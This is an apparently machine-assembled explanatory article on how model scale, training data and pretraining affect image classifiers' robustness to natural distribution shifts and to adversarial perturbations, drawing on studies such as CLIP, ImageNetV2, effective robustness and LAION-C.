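# How scale changes natural-shift robustness, human-like errors and adversarial robustness

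## Terms and measurements: classifiers, distribution shift and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and names what it shows. Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training procedure sets from examples. Researchers call a classifier robust if its answers stay correct when the pictures change. To test this, they photograph the same kinds of object in new places, or add noise and blur by computer. Some compare the classifier's mistakes with people's, and others search for changes that are too small for a person to notice but cause the classifier to answer incorrectly.

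Several of these measurements improve as models grow, but robustness to adversarial attacks hardly changes. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, compared image models of increasing size on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. Accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest model to 74% for the largest, which has about 22 billion parameters. The largest model also reached a shape bias of 87% on images whose shape suggested one class and whose texture suggested another. This means that 87% of the answers that matched either cue followed the shape, as people's answers mostly do. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, attacked three sizes of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters, on the task of retrieving matching photographs from a collection. The models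 scored between 84% and 89% on untouched photographs, but all three scored below 1.6% after an attack that moved each colour value by little more than 1% of its range. The contrast between the two experiments is only suggestive, because they used different tasks, different measures and different ranges of model size.

### Classifiers, ImageNet and pretraining

For a picture $x$, a neural network classifier computes one score $z_k$ for each class $k$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

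$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The prediction $f(x)$ is the class with the highest $p_k$. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes how this rule divides the space of all possible pictures into regions with different labels, separated by a surface called the decision boundary. Robustness can then be described geometrically, by how far and in which direction a picture can move before it enters a region with the wrong label.

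The usual test bed is ImageNet. The full collection has about 14 million labelled pictures, but the name usually refers to the subset used in an annual competition from 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give its final size as 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers collected pictures by entering class names and synonyms, in several languages, into image search engines, then paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the right object. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. Many classes are narrow (120 are dog breeds). Because the organisers withheld the test labels, most researchers report accuracy on the validation images and call it test accuracy.

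Many older classifiers learned only from those 1.28 million images. Large models now begin with pretraining, a first round of training on a much bigger collection. ViT-22B, the 22-billion-parameter model of Djolonga and colleagues, learned from about 4 billion images with semi-automatic labels. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text, collected from the internet. CLIP has one network that turns pictures into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

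Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a task by continuing to train it on the task's own examples. A linear probe takes less computation because it freezes the model and trains only a final layer of class scores. The ObjectNet figures of 46% and 74% come from linear probes trained on ImageNet. Zero-shot use skips the task's training examples, though the model may have seen the same kinds of objects in pretraining; CLIP's 400 million training pairs surely included many dogs. With CLIP, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the classifier returns the class whose caption vector lies closest to the picture's vector. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all of ImageNet's training pictures. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), fine-tuning CLIP models on ImageNet lowers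 their effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted pictures beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

### What "scale" refers to

Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the compute, which is the total arithmetic that training requires. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) treats the three as separate quantities and fits a separate curve to each. They are not independent, however. For language models, *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the usual approximation

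$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of text fragments that the model processes in training, and $C$ the number of arithmetic operations. Doubling both $N$ and $D$ quadruples $C$.

Large models therefore usually differ from small ones in all three respects at once. Before CLIP, Visual N-Grams had reached 11.5% accuracy on ImageNet by matching pictures to class names, though it was built from a network already trained on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues point out that CLIP had ten times as much data, needed nearly 100 times as much compute per prediction, probably used over 1,000 times as much training compute, and had a newer design. Comparing the two systems therefore can't show which of these differences made CLIP more accurate.

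Comparisons within one family of models are cleaner. The eight models in the main CLIP series all trained on the same 400 million pairs for the same number of passes, so the data stayed fixed while model size and compute varied. Even within a family, though, compute can rise with little change in the number of parameters. The two smallest models in the comparison by Djolonga and colleagues, B/32 and B/16, have almost the same number of parameters, but B/16 cuts each picture into squares 16 pixels wide instead of 32, which gives it four times as many pieces and requires roughly four times the compute. It scores 56% on ObjectNet against 46% for B/32. So 10 of the 28 points between the smallest model and ViT-22B come from a step that adds compute and hardly any parameters. The amount of data can also mean either the number of distinct pictures or the total processed, counting repeats. CLIP went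 through its pairs 32 times and ViT-22B went through its images about three times, so each processed roughly 12 billion pictures during training, although ViT-22B had ten times as many distinct ones.

### Natural shifts, synthetic shifts and adversarial perturbations

A natural distribution shift is a change in the kind of picture that arises without anyone choosing pictures to cause errors. The first test sets built to measure this on ImageNet date from 2019. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could to assemble 10,000 new pictures, now known as ImageNetV2. Classifiers lost about 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new pictures, and the best fell from 83% to 72%. The classifiers that ranked highest on the old pictures also ranked highest on the new ones, so Recht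 and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder, not because a decade of tuning on the old pictures had inflated the old scores.

Synthetic shifts are computer alterations of existing images, made without regard to the model under test. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the benchmark ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, motion blur and pixelation, to ImageNet's validation images at five strengths each.

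An adversarial perturbation also alters an existing picture, but someone computes it to make a classifier fail. For example, a search procedure might adjust a faint pattern added to a photograph of a bus until a particular network returns "ostrich". The pattern depends on the network the attacker used, whereas the fog in ImageNet-C is the same for every classifier tested. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), however, counts adversarial perturbations among the synthetic shifts, because both modify existing images.

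Some test sets fit none of these descriptions well. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs, but its makers selected them because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rises from 31% to 84% across the models in Djolonga and colleagues' study, and part of that rise may only show that newer models don't share the ResNet-50's particular weaknesses.

The kinds of change need separate names because robustness to one often doesn't carry over to another. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP models beat standard ImageNet models on natural shifts but not on ImageNet-C.

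### Three error rates

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the process that produces the usual pictures and their correct labels, and let $(x, y)$ be one picture and its label. The ordinary error rate of a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{err}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws from $\mathcal{D}$. In words, this is how often the classifier is wrong on pictures of the usual kind. The error under shift has the same form, with a different source of pictures $\mathcal{D}'$, such as the photographs in ObjectNet:

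$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}$$

The adversarial error returns to the usual pictures but lets an attacker add a change $\delta$ to each of them, up to a size $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this form but replaces the count of mistakes with a smooth loss. For adversarial error, a picture counts as a mistake if even one allowed $\delta$ makes the classifier get it wrong. Robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial error. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because the attacker may leave the picture unchanged.

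Adversarial error takes the worst case over the permitted changes to each picture, then averages over pictures. If the adversarial error is 40%, no permitted change causes a mistake on the other 60% of pictures. People often call adversarial error "the worst case", but this describes only the first step. If the worst case were also taken over pictures, the error would be 100% as soon as the classifier got one picture wrong.

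Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as $\min_\delta \Pr(f(x+\delta)=y)$, with the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, this formula requires the attacker to use the same $\delta$ for every image. An attacker who can choose a different $\delta$ for each image does at least as well, and usually much better.

Ordinary error is easy to estimate by running the classifier on a test set and counting mistakes. Adversarial error is harder to estimate, because nobody can try every $\delta$. Researchers instead run strong search procedures, such as AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and count the pictures the classifier still gets right. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these failed.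 Measured accuracy can depend heavily on the attack. When Belousov and colleagues tested a simple defence, mirroring each picture before classifying it, accuracy was 31% under one attack and 1% under another with the same $\varepsilon$.

### Perturbation budgets

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how we measure the size of $\delta$. The two most common measures, or norms, are $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single value in the picture, and $\ell_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

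A standard digital image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue, and each number ranges from 0 to 255. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 4/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, an attacker may change all of these numbers at once, each by at most 4. The change is hard to see. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers. Each can shift by any of nine amounts, from −4 to +4, so the attacker can choose among about $9^{150528}$ images, a number with more than 143,000 digits.

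Changing every number by the full 4/255 gives a change of about 6.1 in the $\ell_2$ norm. This exceeds the $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.5 that Taori and colleagues use, but a handful of pixels could each change by much more than 4/255 within those budgets. Robust accuracies under different norms or budgets are therefore not comparable. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, is 8/255, while Belousov and colleagues used 3/255 on larger photographs.

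### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, as anyone can if they are public, and can use them to compute the gradient, which is how the model's loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has gone over the budget, and repeats. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and read the outputs. They may use many queries to estimate which direction to change the pixels, or construct adversarial pictures on a substitute model and try them on the target. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks and measured 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and 64% against weaker black-box attacks.

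Accuracy under attack also depends on whether the attacker knows about the defence. Belousov and colleagues tested a defence that reduces each colour channel to four levels before the image reaches the model. Accuracy was 55% when the attack ignored this step and 46% when the attack took it into account.

### The first attacks and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's classification, and found a barely visible one for every network and picture they tried. Other networks often misclassified the altered pictures too, including some trained on different data. A classifier still got about half of a set of handwritten digits right under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, while adversarial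 changes roughly a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to compute such changes from a single gradient, which was fast enough to use during training. Adversarial training uses the current model to compute attacks on the training pictures, then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the attacked pictures correctly. It recomputes the attacks throughout training because each adjustment makes the old ones out of date. On handwritten digits, with attacks that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, adversarial training reduced the error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%.

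Mądry and colleagues later wrote the procedure as one problem, in which $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $L$ for the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. Their version used many gradient steps for each attack, which gives better protection but multiplies the computation required. Belousov and colleagues call adversarial training computationally prohibitive for large-scale pretraining. Neither ViT-22B nor CLIP used it, so any resistance they have to attacks would have to come from scale or the data.

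## Robustness to natural distribution shift and how it grows with data and model size

Larger models usually classify more images correctly than smaller ones, both on ordinary images and under distribution shift. Their higher accuracy under shift may therefore come from better recognition in general, rather than from being less affected by the shift. Effective robustness is a measure meant to separate these two effects.

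### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of comparing robustness with two hypothetical models. Model A classifies 80% of ordinary images and 75% of shifted ones correctly, while model B classifies 90% and 76% correctly. B is more accurate under shift, but it loses 14 points where A loses only 5, so it seems odd to call B more robust. Comparing the drops doesn't work well either, because the typical drop depends on a model's accuracy on ordinary images.

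Their solution is to compare each model with what an ordinary model of the same accuracy would score. They took 78 standard models, trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any special measure for robustness, and plotted each one's accuracy under shift against its ordinary accuracy. They then fitted a curve $\beta$ through the points. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above that curve:

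$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}(f))$$

Percentages are an awkward scale for such a fit because going from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only a fiftieth. Researchers therefore stretch both axes near their ends, for example by replacing each accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below $x$. On these axes, $\beta$ is close to a straight line.

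Suppose the line passes through the origin with a slope of 0.7, so that $\beta(a) = \Phi(0.7\,\Phi^{-1}(a))$. For model A, $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)$ is 0.84, and 0.7 times this is 0.59. Since $\Phi(0.59)$ is 0.722, a standard model with A's accuracy would get 72.2% of the shifted pictures right. A got 75%, so its effective robustness is 2.8 points. The same calculation predicts 81.5% for B, so B's effective robustness is −5.5 points. A larger model, C, gets 95% of ordinary pictures and 87.5% of shifted ones right. C beats A by 12.5 points under shift, but its effective robustness is zero because the curve predicts 87.5% for a model with 95% ordinary accuracy.

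A change to a model can also raise $\rho$ without being useful, by lowering ordinary accuracy faster than accuracy under shift. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that an intervention causes, and say that a useful method should improve both measures.

### Why the accuracies fall on a line

The measure only makes sense if standard models lie close to one curve. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to find out how widely this holds. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, a straight line on stretched axes accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy under shift. The figure was 99.5% for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on a re-collected version of that dataset, and 98.4% for models that classified satellite images from later years than their training images. Nearest-neighbour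 classifiers and other methods older than deep learning fell on the same lines as neural networks.

When Miller and colleagues changed model size, training length or the number of training images (from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10), accuracy rose or fell, but the models stayed on the line. Earlier theory had not predicted this regularity; it only bounded the gap between the two accuracies by a measure of distance between the two kinds of data, which leaves a wide range of possible scores.

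Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which the line appears. There are two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a "picture" is a list of $d$ numbers. Pictures of one class form a bell-shaped cloud around a point $\mu$, those of the other class form a cloud around $-\mu$, and both clouds have spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier adds up the numbers in a picture with weights $\theta$ and answers according to the sign of the total. If $\theta$ has length one, the total for a picture of class $+1$ has mean $\theta\cdot\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, so

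$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The shift moves the centre of the cloud to $a\mu + b\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and changes the spread to $c\sigma$. Putting these into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shift}}) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) + \frac{b}{c\,\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

Without its last term, this is a straight line with slope $a/c$, the same for every classifier. The last term is tiny when $d$ is large, because two independently chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. With 100,000 dimensions, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about 0.003.

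A larger or better-trained model can find weights that point more nearly along $\mu$, which raises its accuracy both before and after the shift. Training can't prepare it for $\Delta$, because the training data doesn't depend on $\Delta$. Its accuracy under shift can therefore improve without any gain in effective robustness. The proof covers only linear classifiers and Gaussian data, and photographs aren't Gaussian, although nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line when Miller and colleagues simulated the setting.

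The formula also implies some exceptions. A model pretrained on other data can end up above the line if those data carry some information about $\Delta$. An adversary who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta = -\theta$, which makes $\theta\cdot\Delta$ equal to −1, about 300 times its typical size under a random shift. The line should also break if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. When Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures have.

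Some natural shifts are irregular too. On tissue samples from a hospital that was absent from the training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data, combined with input features irrelevant to the label, can even reverse the relation, so that more accurate models do worse under shift. The line is common in image benchmarks, but anyone who uses effective robustness on a new kind of data has to check first that the line holds there.

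### The small gains of ImageNet models

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that few methods lifted a model above the line. Of these models, 86 used some intervention intended to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or special ways of altering the training images. These interventions helped little or not at all on sets of new photographs like ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Training on larger and more diverse data was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts.

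Training on much more data did not help much. EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), a large network that used 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 where the curve predicted a loss of 8.6, which gives it an effective robustness of 1.1 points. Taori and colleagues call this the best case, although they also list an effective robustness of 2.1 points for a less accurate network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so most of the gap remained after a two-hundredfold increase in data. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so a big dataset was evidently not sufficient. The two networks also differed in size and training method, which makes it hard to attribute all of EfficientNet-L2's 1.1 points to the data.

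Taori and colleagues also varied the amount of data directly, by training on random subsets of ImageNet as small as a thirty-second of its size and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. They caution that all of these sets were smaller than ImageNet, and that extra data might have a different effect once accuracy on ordinary pictures is nearly saturated.

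Robustness to synthetic shifts often failed to carry over to natural ones. Among models outside the standard group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

Results were better on ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Models trained with extra data reached an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, and one adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points while also gaining 5.7 points of plain accuracy under shift. The apparent size of the gains depends a good deal on the test set. ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the natural shifts, so models have little room to show a large gain on it.

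### CLIP on shifted pictures

A year later the gains were no longer small. Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet. These are the percentages of pictures that each model classified correctly:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
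| ImageNet Sketch (drawings) | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet (unusual scenes and viewpoints) | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs a ResNet-50 got wrong) | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

The two models tie on ImageNet, so the last column is roughly CLIP's effective robustness, as long as the ResNet-101 lies near the curve for standard models. The ImageNet-A figure exaggerates the difference, because that set consists of images a ResNet-50 got wrong, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the same network. Taori and colleagues had already noticed that this kind of difficulty disappears quickly. Among models more accurate than the ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The results on sketches, renditions and ObjectNet don't have this problem, and are still far beyond anything in the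 2020 collection. Averaged over seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and under shift.

CLIP's advantage is mostly in effective robustness, and it can disappear from the raw scores on ImageNetV2, the mildest shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* compared several CLIP models with standard ones and found that the CLIP models had higher effective robustness on every natural shift but no advantage in relative robustness on ImageNetV2.

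Radford and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, which they equate with about three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's collection procedure, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on the sketches. Nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness vanished because the curve now predicted a much higher score under shift, while the model's actual score had barely changed.

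OpenAI's announcement of CLIP explains the result by comparing standard classifiers to a student who passes an exam by studying only past papers. A zero-shot model has not trained on ImageNet's examples, so its ImageNet score is a fairer indication of how it performs on other data. Radford and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where they note that CLIP's unusually large and varied training set or its use of language in training could have made it robust whether or not it was adapted to ImageNet.

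### What CLIP's gain comes from

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: training set size, the kind of pictures in the training set, language in training, written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match pictures with text.

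To isolate the effect of language, one study needed images with both class labels and real captions. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so the study traced 463,622 of its training images back to their original titles, descriptions and tags. It then trained one network on the images and captions, as CLIP does, and the same kind of image network on the images and class labels alone. On most shifts both fell on the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, improved accuracy but added no effective robustness.

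In their other main experiment, Fang and colleagues did the reverse and removed language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures that was known to give robust models. They took an image network that had learned from the pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names to label about 1.7 million pictures, and trained an ordinary classifier on those. The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

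Prompts and the training loss contributed little to effective robustness. In over a hundred trials with different prompts, some wordings raised it, but only by lowering accuracy, and Fang and colleagues produced the same effect by mixing a classifier's answers with random guesses. Networks trained with contrastive losses on ImageNet pictures alone showed little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation was the kind of pictures in the training set. On this account, language helps indirectly, because captions let researchers use a wide variety of web pictures without paying for labels.

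Fang and colleagues have strong evidence against language as the source of CLIP's robustness, since their comparisons used the same pictures. Their evidence against dataset size is weaker. They did not test it themselves but relied on random-subset experiments by Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues, all of which used far fewer pictures than CLIP's 400 million. Their own models also had less than half of CLIP's accuracy in the YFCC comparison. They attribute the gain to a more "diverse" distribution, but they varied the source of the pictures, and YFCC differs from ImageNet in many ways, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of diversity.

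A result from Miller and colleagues suggests which property of the data might matter. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet for other tasks. On satellite images, these networks were more accurate than networks trained from scratch but lay on the same line. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, tested at locations absent from the training data, they lay on a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's pictures show objects from many viewpoints, which helps with a camera in a new place, whereas all satellite images are taken from directly above. In terms of their formula, pretraining would help when the extra data contain information about the direction of the shift.

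Model size seems to play a different role from training data. According to Fang and colleagues, the original CLIP experiments showed that architecture and size made no difference to effective robustness within the CLIP series. This suggests that training data determines which line a family of models lies on, and size determines how far along it a model gets. ObjectNet accuracy rises from the smallest vision transformer to ViT-22B, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of that gain is effective robustness.

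### Whether web data already contain the test

If pretraining helps by supplying information about the shift, CLIP's results may be less impressive than they look. CLIP learned from 400 million web images, and the web is full of sketches, paintings, cartoons and badly lit photographs. ImageNet Sketch may therefore not be a shift for CLIP at all, and comparing it with a ResNet-101 would then mean comparing a model that has seen many drawings with one that has seen almost none. OpenAI reports that CLIP does poorly on kinds of images missing from its pretraining data. For example, it read only 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for people.

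In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) examine this objection by searching LAION, a public collection of web pictures and captions that many open models use for training, for the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They easily found similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression artefacts. For test sets defined by style, they cite two papers by Mayilvahanan and colleagues as evidence of overlap with LAION. In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP-style models without the web pictures most similar to the test images, and performance dropped on some test sets but stayed high overall. In 2024 they separated LAION's pictures by style and found that examples in the same style as the test accounted for a significant part of the performance. CLIP's success therefore apparently doesn't require near-copies of the test pictures, although having seen drawings does help a model recognise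 drawings.

To test web-trained models on distortions absent from their training data, Li and colleagues invented six that are so artificial they should hardly occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs with matching colours. The others cut it into bent vertical lines, displace strips of it, alternate the brightness of its squares like a checkerboard, or cover it with geometric shapes or with patches from other pictures. Each distortion comes in five strengths, and the classifier chooses among 16 broad categories such as dog, boat or chair. Nineteen people did the same task in a darkened laboratory, seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds and giving 11,400 answers in total.

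| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Displaced strips ("glitched") | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Brightness checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

These figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. The best single model, the large vision transformer EVA-G, averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, against 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Networks trained only on ImageNet mostly scored between 19% and 24%, so large pretrained models can handle some kinds of picture that were never in their training data.

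Increasing network size considerably improved accuracy on the distorted pictures. Of two ConvNeXt networks pretrained on LAION, the much larger one scored 54.8% on these pictures and the smaller one 42.3%, though their ImageNet scores were close, at 88.6% and 87.6%. A medium-sized vision transformer pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million pictures reached 47.1% on the distorted pictures, more than the smaller ConvNeXt, so pretraining on web pictures was not decisive by itself.

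LAION-C only partly answers the objection. Its distortions are synthetic, and Taori and colleagues found synthetic robustness to be a poor guide to natural robustness, so success on LAION-C doesn't prove that CLIP's results on sketches came from anything more than familiarity with sketches. The largest margins over people may also have other explanations. Li and colleagues suggest that some models may cope well with covered pictures because their training involved filling in hidden pieces, and that models probably use bits of background visible between the stickers. The human comparison is also a little less firm than it might seem. Although people gave 11,400 answers in total, each person saw only two of the six distortions, so each "best person" is the best of about six.

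Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a large CLIP-style model on pictures with the same six distortions, and its accuracy on the vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. They did this to prove that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify. The 42-point gain from exposure to a distortion is as large as most of the differences between CLIP and the ResNet-101, and it fits the view that exposure on the web produced much of CLIP's lead.

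However, training on web images does not make a model immune to the edits common in them. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of such edits, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast, to the inputs of six large models from OpenAI and Meta. The edits changed the models' output vectors enough for Liu and colleagues to call the models generally non-robust, and reduced accuracy on tasks that used the vectors.

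### Question answering and other language tasks

Language models show a similar pattern, though researchers have measured it less often, usually with SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages of text. In 2020, John Miller and colleagues built new SQuAD test sets and reported that accuracy on the new questions rose in line with accuracy on the old ones. Radford and colleagues say that study found little evidence of effective robustness, much as Taori and colleagues had found for images, and contrast it with work on sentiment analysis, where pretraining did improve relative robustness.

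In 2022, Awadalla and colleagues extended the question-answering work to more than 350 models and 16 datasets. In many cases, a model's accuracy on the original test determined its accuracy under shift, regardless of its size or design. Models used zero-shot or with a few examples in the prompt were more robust than fully fine-tuned ones. CLIP likewise became less robust when Radford and colleagues fitted it to ImageNet.

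Swag is a language counterpart to ImageNet-A. It tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a described scene, and its creators removed items that existing models answered easily. According to Taori and colleagues, the best model scored 59% when Swag appeared, compared with 85% for an expert person. Two months later BERT, a newly pretrained language model, scored 86%. The filtering had made Swag hard mainly for the models used to filter it, so a steep rise on such a test is weak evidence of general robustness.

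### Where larger models do no better

Most of the evidence so far concerns scores averaged over a whole test set. Studies from 2026 of narrower domains or individual answers find less benefit from size.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) measures how well models pretrained on microscope images of tissue withstand changes in staining and image quality. Small models and older networks did worst, but models with over a billion parameters were no more robust than medium-sized ones, and sometimes less. The study attributes the differences to the variety of the pretraining data and to design. That agrees with Fang and colleagues, but the models came from different developers and differed in more than size, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause.

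*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) measures how often models that answer questions about pictures change their answers when the picture is altered. Larger versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, were generally more accurate than smaller ones but often changed their answers at least as frequently. The effect was strongest for text laid over the picture, possibly because larger models read better and so give more weight to misleading text, though the results don't establish this. The study calls its perturbations natural, but overlaid text is an edit to an existing image, so here it counts as a synthetic shift.

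Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for tasks on which a larger model does worse than a smaller one from the same family (inverse scaling). They tested 19 open models that take pictures and text, with 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, on 29,386 questions from eight standard benchmarks. For every pair of models in a family, and every category with at least 20 questions, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and those that only the larger one got right. They recorded inverse scaling when the smaller model was ahead by at least five questions.

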